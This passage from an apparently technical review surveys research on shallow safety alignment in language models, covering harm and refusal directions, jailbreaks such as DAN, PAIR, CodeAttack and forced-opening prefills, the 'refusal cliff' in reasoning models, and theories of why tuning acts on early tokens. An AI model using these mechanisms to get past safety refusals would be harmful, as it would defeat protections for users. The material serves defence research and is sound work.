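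Harm and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues used the models' mistakes to tell the two signals apart. They compared activations for the mistakes with two clusters, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it answered. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the last template token, the pattern reversed. Activations therefore followed harm at the last request token and the model's response at the last template token.

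The difference in means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine between them is only about 0.1. By itself, this is weak evidence that the directions are distinct, because activations at different tokens differ for many reasons. Kwon also found a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and at first took it to mean that refusal was a separate feature. Kwon later withdrew that interpretation because refusals of harmless questions with alarming words had made the directions look further apart than they were.

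Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't distinguish them either. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. "No" is typical of refusals, but here it means the request is harmless. The table shows the typical answers.

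| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| How to make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. The direction evidently promotes words of refusal, even where "No" means that the request is harmless. The cake request is less informative, because a direction that promotes "No" would leave that answer unchanged however the model represented the request. The unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence for Zhao and colleagues' reading that the model still classified the request as harmless.

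In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues described "refusal direction" as a functional name and suggested that, for a language model, refusing may simply mean producing certain tokens. That would fit the shallow hypothesis, since a model that had learned only to produce those tokens would be unlikely to stop halfway through an answer.

Several kinds of jailbreak prompt lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high, and fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activations fall into. Latent Guard was 75% accurate on prompts that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text.

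Part of this signal predates safety tuning. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that directions from late in pretraining affected the tuned model modestly and in the expected way, while directions from any stage of post-training had a much stronger effect. Tuning may therefore have strengthened or reshaped the signal.

### Four directions and three ways to fail

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for the same two signals while the model was writing. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of response: refusals, ordinary helpful answers, and harmful answers, which they obtained by removing the refusal direction. The differences between these averages give two more directions:

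$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{helpful}}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions from the prompt and the response were all closely aligned at layer 12. By layer 27, the two harm directions were still aligned with each other, as were the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal had become nearly perpendicular. In Qwen-2.5-7B, harm and refusal were less distinct during the response, with a cosine of 0.69 between their directions at layer 27.

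The team then measured successful prompts from three known attacks. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR has another language model reword the request repeatedly, and CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task. The table describes the signals in Llama.

| Attack | Harm signal at the prompt | Refusal signal at the prompt | Harm signal during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Suppressed | High |
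| PAIR | Below zero | Active | High |
| CodeAttack | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

DAN produced the failure that Zhao and colleagues had described, in which a model registers harm but does not refuse. With PAIR, the model did not register the harm, and it answered even though its refusal signal was active, which is hard to explain with the harm and refusal signals alone. With CodeAttack, both signals were weak. "The model knew and complied anyway" is therefore a poor description of jailbreaks in general. The three patterns were less distinct in Qwen, where DAN and PAIR left both signals at moderate to high values.

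Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, even if it missed the harm in the request, but their measurements are also consistent with a weaker interpretation. They plotted each attack at the response token where its signal peaked, which shows that the signal appeared at some point but not that it lasted. The response direction also came from comparing harmful text with harmless text, so it may react to the subject of the words just written. Kwon found that such readings depend heavily on those words. In one small model, the harm reading at the start of the response was 2.80 when the model was about to refuse. It was 0.22 after a forced agreeable opening, and even lower, at −0.82, when the forced words introduced a fun fact.

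### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues tried to repair the gap by training models so that harm and refusal signals appear together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activations at the last request token and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activations at the template token and the refusal direction. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

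$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $m$ is a target. If $m$ is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. A second pair of losses does the same for the first 32 response tokens. Two further terms teach explicit refusals and use a KL penalty to keep harmless answers close to the original model's.

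Each term in these formulas raises or lowers only its own signal, so the coupling must arise because both signals rise on the same prompts. The coupling appeared in the layers the team trained, where the harm and refusal directions became much more similar, and in the layers after them.

The next table compares the method with others on two models. "Attacks" is the average success rate of PAIR, CodeAttack and two other prompt attacks, and "safe refused" is the share of safe XSTest questions that the model refused. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are earlier methods that train a model so that its activations on harmful text move away from their usual values.

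| Training | Attacks, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks, Qwen-2.5-7B | Safe refused, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| SFT on the same data as HARC | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |
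| HARC with DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 5.7% |

HARC resisted attacks well and refused fewer safe questions than the original models did, though it did not have the lowest attack success rate on either model. Average scores on general tasks hardly changed. SFT is the fairest comparison because it used the same prompts, but it lacked the KL penalty, which may explain some of the difference in over-refusal.

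Chua and colleagues expected the response losses to catch attacks that hide the harm in the prompt. But training with only the prompt losses or only the response losses lowered the average attack success rate about as much as training with both. The two single-loss versions stopped different attacks, and combining the losses mainly reduced over-refusal. CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to stop. Its success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. The method strengthens prompt and response signals that the model already produces, and CodeAttack prompts produce very little of either.

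Similar training worked on Llama-3.1-70B, where CodeAttack's success rate fell from 68.8% to 24.2% and the other attacks' rates fell to under 1%. But someone with access to the weights could undo the protection in the smaller models with about 160 harmful examples. The main tests used prompts alone, so they do not show whether a model trained this way could stop after a forced opening.

### What a forced opening leaves unchanged

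Prompt attacks can weaken the harm signal because they change the prompt. Prefilling adds words only to the response, and a language model computes the activations at each position from the tokens up to that point, so the harm signal at the prompt stays unchanged.

Kwon, an independent researcher, used this fact to study how prefilling works in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, forcing a three-word agreeable opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model then answered had an average harm score of 0.975 on a probe at the last prompt token, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. As Kwon points out, the architecture guarantees that prefilling leaves this score unchanged. But the score was high to begin with, so a failure to detect harm does not explain the compliance.

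The strength of the signal did matter with a milder opening, where the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer.

To find where the forced opening takes effect, Kwon added the harm direction back to the activations at different points across the opening and the next 18 tokens.

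| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| One token at the onset | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |

The important part was therefore longer than one token but ended well before the end. The "first half" includes the forced opening as well as about seven tokens that the model wrote. When Kwon added the direction only to the tokens after the opening, at most 3% of refusals came back, so the later tokens helped only in combination with the opening.

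Any large disturbance might interrupt the model's output and bring back a refusal, so Kwon also added random directions of the same length. At one setting, the harm direction restored refusals on 48% of requests, compared with an average of 14% for the random directions. On requests not used to compute the harm direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. Individual random directions restored refusals on 0% to 60% of requests, so disturbance alone explained part of the effect. Kwon also tried a more drastic edit, replacing the activations at the start of the response with the average for harmful prompts. This restored every refusal, but so did the control, which used the average for harmless prompts.

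A different edit worked better. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it was refusing and when it was complying after a forced opening, then added it to the activations at the early tokens the model wrote under attack. Refusals of new requests rose from almost none to 74%, while a random vector of the same size restored none. In Phi-3-mini, from another developer, the figures were 69% and 2%. Since the difference came from text in which the model was already refusing, it probably carried information about how to word a refusal as well as about the decision to refuse.

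### Ordinary text continuation

Kwon then asked whether the forced opening defeats something specific to safety or influences the response as any opening would. Attention lets each new token draw on earlier ones. Kwon blocked the early response tokens from attending to the forced opening and, as a control, blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

| Model | Harmful content, no block | Opening blocked | Control |
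|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, aligned | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Blocking the opening cut harmful content by similar amounts in the aligned and base models. The base models had no safety tuning to overcome, so most of the opening's effect must come from ordinary text continuation. Safety tuning affected how the model responded once the opening was blocked. The aligned model then refused 24% of the time, up from 3%, and shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal tokens as the base model did.

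In another control, which fits this account, the forced opening was just as agreeable but introduced a poem. The model wrote no harmful instructions, so the continuation depended on what the opening introduced rather than its friendly tone.

The opening of a response can also bring out safer behaviour in a base model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B on XSTest. When the response began with "I sorry", the model refused safe and unsafe questions alike. When it began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", the model was more selective, closer to the tuned versions of the same model. It then often reasoned about the request before answering. It planned an explanation for a harmless question about stopping a Python process, but described an unsafe request as serious and illegal. The base model could already tell such requests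 apart, and the opening affected whether it used that ability.

These results support the shallow hypothesis in one respect, since tuning had done little to stop the aligned model from continuing a harmful answer. But they also weaken a successful prefill as evidence about tuning, because the base model depends on the opening in much the same way. Kwon, the sole author, counted refusals by searching for stock phrases and ran most of the experiments on mechanism on two small models. Forced openings also worked, though less completely, on models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the aligned 7-billion-parameter model, however, blocking attention did not clearly bring refusals back.

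Forcing the opening of a response doesn't change the prompt's activations, so a monitor that reads them will work the same with or without a forced opening. Kwon's probe was not reliable enough for this. It gave unsafe XSTest questions an average score of only 0.49, because their wording differed from that of its training examples, and it flagged 12% of the safe ones. Such a monitor also has the weakness that CodeAttack exploits, since it can only read a signal that the model has produced.

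### A decision tied to the chat template

Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal at the last template token, which is the same in every conversation. They looked there because removing the template tokens that follow the request greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Removing those tokens also makes the text stop looking like a conversation with an assistant, so the drop in refusals does not prove that the tokens themselves compute the refusal.

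Leong and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that, across various safety-tuned models, attention tended to shift from the request to the chat template when the request was harmful. They argue that the template tokens gather information about the request, and that the models rely too heavily on this summary as a shortcut for assessing harm. They call this template-anchored safety alignment.

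It is easy to see how training could produce such a shortcut. In nearly all the tuning data, the same few tokens sit between the request and the response, and whether to refuse has to be settled by the time they end. A model can meet its training objective by making the assessment there and nowhere else. But a prompt that distorts the summary at that one point can then get past the safeguard, even if the harm is plain from the request. And once the response has begun, the model meets no more template tokens, so nothing prompts it to assess the conversation again. (Some defences put the template tokens back into a response partway through.)

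Template anchoring concerns the end of the template, and shallow alignment concerns the start of the response, which follows it. Anchoring may explain why tuning would act mainly on the opening of the response, but the attention measurements show where a model gathers information, not how far tuning has shifted its output probabilities. Leong and colleagues report that detaching the safety mechanism from the template region is a promising way to reduce vulnerability to jailbreaks, which suggests that the dependence on the template comes from training rather than the architecture.

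### The refusal cliff

The term "first response token" is ambiguous for reasoning models. They write a long chain of thought between special tokens before answering, so the term could mean the first token of the reasoning or the first token of the answer, which may come thousands of tokens later.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) traced a refusal signal through the reasoning. They trained a linear probe on last-layer activations from 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

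In several models with poor safety records, the score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then dropped suddenly at the last few tokens before the answer, a pattern Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. Two of the models they studied most closely were versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they had learned to reason by imitating it. In safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, the score dropped little or not at all, and in some it rose at the end.

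The drop occurs at the fixed set of template tokens that closes the reasoning. The change from ordinary words to special tokens cannot fully explain it, because harmless prompts and safer models go through the same kind of change without a similar drop. The probe's training examples differed in harm as well as in refusal, so the probe may have picked up the harm signal during the reasoning. The plateau would then indicate that the model registered harm, not that it was going to refuse.

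Causal tests support the idea that something suppresses refusal at the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues scored each attention head by how much its output at the cliff raised or lowered the refusal score. A small share of heads lowered it strongly, and disabling the top 3% brought the attack success rate below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer also shrank the cliff and increased refusals, so the content of the reasoning seems to contribute to the drop.

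Their proposed repair, Cliff-as-a-Judge, trains on the examples with the largest drops in the score. An example whose score reaches 0.9 during the reasoning and ends at 0.2 has a drop of 0.7. The table shows attack success rates for the two distilled models with no repair and after training on different selections from about 40,000 safety examples. JailbreakBench contains plain harmful requests, and the WildJailbreak prompts contain disguised ones.

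| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama-8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest cliff | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples gave most of the protection and lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by about one point or less, compared with two to two and a half points for training on the full set. The team did not test a random sample of 700 for comparison. Guo and colleagues restored refusals in a fine-tuned model with as few as ten safety examples, so a small set might have worked well however the examples were chosen.

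*First Token Matters* (2026), a study of safety failures in reasoning models, uses a different refusal vector and finds a drop at the opposite end of the reasoning, around the first generated token, in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one of these models, the drop also occurred on harmless prompts, so it was not specific to unsafe behaviour. Where a refusal signal appears to fail depends partly on how researchers define the signal.

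### Where reasoning models decide

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025, revised 2026), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi avoided the problem by looking at outcomes. They had four open models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers for each chain. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

In all four models, scores varied less among answers that followed the same chain of reasoning than across all answers. If the outcome were fixed before the reasoning began, the choice of chain would make no difference. If the chain fully determined the outcome, with every answer scoring 0 after one chain and 1 after another, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was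 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined the score.

The team then took prompts for which different reasoning chains led to opposite outcomes, cut the chains off after each sentence, and had the model finish ten times from each point. In the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one prompt about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 after an opening sentence in which the model was trying to work out how someone might do it, and 0.00 after one in which it noted that someone was asking. The framing does not explain everything, since another sentence about trying to work it out scored 0.18. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models had learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome emerged gradually during the reasoning.

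The early decision and the late cliff in the distilled Llama model may be compatible, because Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which the model could either refuse or comply, while Yin and colleagues averaged over harmful prompts more generally. The probe score could also stay high after the outcome was settled if it partly reflected harm. Applying the probe to Yamaguchi and colleagues' prompts would show whether its score after the first sentence already differs between chains that end in refusal and those that end in compliance.

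Editing activations also removed refusal less reliably in these models than in models that do not reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction taken either from the end of the prompt or from the reasoning. All four models then complied with more harmful requests, but their scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value.

Distillation may explain why an opening sentence has so much influence. A model that imitates reasoning can learn what deliberation looks like without learning to let it change the outcome. OpenAI instead trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies. The distilled model and GPT-OSS-20B also differ in size and architecture, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training method. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports similar evidence from 32 models. The three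 safest are all reasoning models, two of them from the GPT-OSS family, and the paper finds that distillation may systematically weaken safety.

The distilled Llama model fits the shallow hypothesis most closely. Its refusals can depend on how the output begins, though the output now begins with a sentence of reasoning. The refusal cliff occurs at the end of the reasoning, just before the first token of the answer, and implies that a model can register harm throughout its reasoning and still fail to refuse when the answer starts. GPT-OSS-20B fits neither version well, because no single opening determined its behavior. A hypothesis about the first response token therefore has to specify whether that token begins the reasoning or the answer, and for a model like GPT-OSS-20B there may be no fixed position to specify.

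## Why training concentrates on the early tokens (2025 onward)

If safety tuning mainly changes the opening of a response, the cause could lie in the training data, the training objective, or the order in which a model writes. Each explanation leads to different expectations about models that settle on a refusal late, as some reasoning models do.

### What the training data leave out

Qi and colleagues gave an informal explanation alongside their 2024 measurements. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates responses that people wrote, and people don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse after the first sentence. RLHF, by contrast, scores the model's own responses. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, training almost never penalizes what it would write after a harmful opening. For example, if one response in 1,000 opens harmfully, a batch of 500 has only a 39%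 chance of containing any.

In imitation training, the data lacks examples of recovering from a harmful opening. In RLHF, this gap appears only as training succeeds, because early on the model still writes harmful openings and could learn to abandon them halfway. The explanation therefore has to account for why the model changes its openings before it learns to recover from bad ones. This explanation fits DPO less well, because the rejected response can be a complete harmful answer, and training then acts on tokens deep inside it.

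### Preference data cut short

Another possibility is that the difference between good and bad responses already lies mostly near the start. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025; a different Qi from the one behind the shallow safety alignment hypothesis) tested this for preference data in general in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They cut both responses in every pair to the same fraction of their length, trained reward models on what remained, and tested the models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers. Three of their datasets contain mostly machine-written responses, while the fourth, SHP, contains responses written by people. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

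| Training data and test questions | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, all | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| Skywork, safety only | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback, all | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| UltraFeedback, safety only | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow, all | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
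| RLHFlow, safety only | 67.3 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| SHP, all | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |
| SHP, safety only | 79.1 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 |

Discarding half of each response did little harm. The improvement on RLHFlow is less impressive than it looks, because it came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. An increase that large suggests either that the full responses contained something misleading or that results vary a lot between training runs.

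The results for DPO were similar. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a standard baseline model. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses and 25.2% after training on the first half of each response. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, which was no better than before training.

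The most suggestive result for refusals comes from the Skywork dataset. Keeping only a quarter of each response cut accuracy from 80.7% to 59.8% on ordinary chat, but only from 82.2% to 80.3% on safety questions. This fits the idea that the first sentence usually shows whether a response is a refusal. However, safety accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points on the other three datasets.

A quarter of a 300-token response is 75 tokens, far more than the handful in the shallow safety alignment hypothesis. The test closest to that handful used the first tenth of each response in UltraFeedback, with separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Their accuracy averaged 70.5%, compared with 88% on full responses. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth provided a little over half of the full responses' gain over chance.

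Every cut also kept the start of the response and discarded the end. A good answer is often good throughout, so a reward model trained only on second halves might have done just as well. The experiments show that the early part is often enough to tell two responses apart, but not that the later part is of little use for training.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues let a DPO-trained model write the first tokens of each response and its reference model write the rest. For a given KL divergence from the reference model, these responses earned a higher reward than responses in which every token came from a blend of the two models. So the tuned opening brought more reward per unit of divergence than the tuned remainder did, at least on general instructions and according to one reward model.

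### Where a penalty for harm acts

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a mathematical explanation that would hold even with perfect data. Suppose a function scores the harm of every complete response $y$ from 0 to 1, and training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{base}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with harm as a negative reward, the base model as the reference, and $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. Young then follows how the expected harm of a response changes as the model writes it. Let

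$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)\mid y_1,\dots,y_t]$$

be the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens, if the model itself writes the rest. Before the first token, $h_0$ is the average harm for the prompt. After the last, $h_T$ is the actual harm of the finished response. Each token changes the expectation by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. These changes average zero, because $h_{t-1}$ is already the average over all possible next tokens. Changes at different positions are also uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

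$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Harm}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t, \qquad I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$$

Young calls $I_t$ the harm information at position $t$. It measures how much of the uncertainty about harm the token at that position removes.

In a two-token example, the model's first token begins compliance with probability 0.2 and a refusal otherwise. That token determines the harm, which is 1 after compliance and 0 after a refusal. The expected harm therefore starts at 0.2 and either rises by 0.8 or falls by 0.2. The harm information at the first token is the expected squared change, 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, and at the second token it is zero.

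If a compliant start still turns safe at the second token with probability 0.1, the expected harm is 0.18 before the first token, 0.9 after a compliant one and 0 after a refusal. The first token's harm information is therefore 0.1296. The second token matters only in the 20% of responses that begin with compliance. In those, it raises the expected harm by 0.1 with probability 0.9 and lowers it by 0.9 with probability 0.1, so its harm information is 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.018.

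To connect this to training, Young uses a standard identity. The gradient of expected harm is the average of harm times the gradient of the response's log-probability, and that log-probability is a sum with one term per token. Writing harm as $h_0$ plus all the changes $\Delta_s$ gives a large sum of products, each pairing the change at position $s$ with the gradient term at position $t$. If $s$ comes before $t$, the change has already happened when the model chooses token $t$, and the gradient term averages zero over the possible choices. If $s$ comes after $t$, the change itself averages zero. Only the products with $s = t$ remain:

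$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t\mid y_{<t}}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A position therefore contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes expected harm. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of tokens, $k$, that fully determines a response's harm. Beyond the horizon, $h_t$ is the same whichever token the model picks, so the covariance is zero and there is no training signal. Where the horizon is not sharp, the size of a position's contribution is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$. In the second example, that limit is 0.36 at the first token and 0.13 at the second, in the same units.

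### How an opening can win without a sharp horizon

The second example also gives the reason that the informal explanation leaves out. Suppose training can separately adjust the log-odds of a compliant opening and the log-odds that such an opening leads to harm. Lowering the first initially reduces expected harm at a rate of 0.144 per unit, and lowering the second at a rate of only 0.018. If training follows these slopes in small steps, with no KL penalty, until a compliant opening has a probability of 0.001, such an opening still leads to harm 80% of the time, down from 90%. By then both slopes are close to zero, so training has almost stopped.

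The opening changes more because its slope started eight times steeper. The rarity of harmful openings cannot by itself explain the difference, because it shrinks both slopes by the same factor. Once the opening has changed, little remains to drive further learning.

Young draws a stronger conclusion, that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective and that better optimisation or more data would not make it deeper. This is right if the harm horizon is sharp. In this notation, the RLHF solution given earlier is

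$$P^*(y) \propto P_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}$$

If the first $k$ tokens determine how harmful the response is, the exponential factor depends only on those tokens, and every later prediction is the same as in the base model for any $\lambda$.

Without a sharp horizon, the best model can be deep. With $\lambda$ = 5 in the second example, the best model opens with compliance 2.6% of the time, and such an opening leads to harm only 5.7% of the time, compared with 90% in the base model. A shallow model would be a sign that training stopped before reaching the optimum. Young covers responses without a sharp horizon by assuming that $\lambda$ is small, which makes the KL divergence at each position at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. But Li and Liu measured large shifts at the first token, which shows that safety tuning isn't a small adjustment.

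Real horizons are probably not sharp either. In the prefilling tests by Qi and colleagues, many continuations scored below the maximum for harm even after forty forced tokens. Unless the outcome was fixed in advance for each request, the tokens after the fortieth still affected how harmful the response was.

### Shared weights

Young's result for small $\lambda$ also assumes that each position has its own parameters. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so an update from the first token changes later predictions too. Young extends the analysis to this case and predicts that, beyond the harm horizon, an aligned model will still differ from its base model but will be no more likely than the base model to return to a refusal.

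The first half of this prediction agrees with the data. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 near the twentieth token, but not to zero. The second half does not follow from the proof. Young shows that changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm, but harm is constant there by definition, so nothing can correlate with it, not even a sudden refusal. A refusal habit learned at the opening might well spread to later positions through the shared weights. Young points out that researchers could test this by measuring the divergence and the probability of refusal tokens at many positions inside a harmful answer.

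The analysis also covers only one prompt at a time and assumes a fixed, known measure of harm. Different prompts can have different horizons, and a model might be deep only on the prompts it trained on. A learned reward model may score harm mainly from the opening, which would create a short horizon in training even where the true harm depends on the whole text.

### Predictable text teaches little

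Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute this concentration to the base model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives its later tokens high probability, so training on them has little effect.

They call this tendency autoregressive consistency and state it as an assumption. After some position $t_c$, the base model gives every next token in a training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The push on a token's logit, one minus its probability, is then only 0.01 for a token at 0.99. For supervised fine-tuning on a refusal of length $T$, Lyu and colleagues show that the combined gradient of all the later tokens is at most

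$$(T-t_c)\,\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. DPO has a similar bound, because its gradient is the difference between the gradients for the refusal and the harmful answer, multiplied by a weight. The last step is an induction. If later predictions hardly change in one training step, they remain confident, so they hardly change in the next.

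Lyu and colleagues also measured how confident base models are. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response, and recorded the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token. The average rose steeply over the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that this is high for open-ended text, which can be worded in many ways, and describe the result as a "soft" analogue of the assumption.

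A probability of 0.5 is far from near-certainty, and a token with that probability still gets half of the largest possible push. One of Llama-2's refusals in the experiments of Qi and colleagues was 325 tokens long. If each of its last 320 tokens had a probability of 0.5, their pushes would add up to 160, compared with at most 5 for the first five tokens. Many of these pushes would cancel, since different tokens push the weights in different directions. But the total is large enough that the early tokens need not dominate the gradient. The bound above doesn't rule this out, because it grows with the length of the response.

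The theorem also assumes a limit on how far training moves the weights. If later predictions may change by no more than 0.1, lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.01 lets the weights move only about 3.4 times as far. Much of the guarantee therefore comes from assuming a short enough training run. Lyu and colleagues also assume that training succeeds on the early tokens, so the theorem limits the change at later tokens but doesn't show that early ones change more.

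Supervised fine-tuning on refusals also doesn't teach a model how to leave a harmful answer it has started, because the later tokens in the training examples all follow a refusal. Regardless of the model's confidence, even a large gradient on those tokens would teach it how to continue refusing.

DPO does train on harmful text, lowering the probability of the rejected tokens. The push on a confidently predicted token starts small but grows, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 to 0.5 at a probability of 0.5. The small initial push would therefore not protect a confident prediction for long if nothing else stopped the training.

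A large enough change at the opening may stop DPO from learning at later tokens, because a single weight scales the gradient for every token in both the refusal and the harmful answer. That weight is $\sigma(-\beta k)$, where $k$ is the amount by which training has widened the gap in log-probability between the two answers. It starts at 0.5 and falls as the gap widens. In Llama-3.2-1B, tuning widened the gap at the first token by about 11, which would by itself reduce the weight to 0.25 with $\beta$ = 0.1, and to 0.004 with $\beta$ = 0.5.

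### Gradient decay and base-favoured tokens

A third explanation is token position itself. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that training token by token inevitably gives early tokens a stronger signal. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that produce them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. Later tokens contribute only their own term, and their gradients weaken as they pass through a longer context.

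Bach and colleagues define a measure of the gradient at each position but report no values for it. Base models also learn to predict later tokens well, and in the measurements of Lyu and colleagues they predicted them better than early ones. The argument seems to imply otherwise, because pretraining uses the same loss on long texts. Qi and colleagues found larger gradients at the first tokens during fine-tuning, but this isn't evidence that gradients decay with position, because the loss was also higher there.

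Most of the evidence that Bach and colleagues offer concerns what they call base-favoured tokens. A token $v$ is base-favoured at position $t$ if

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t}) > \pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

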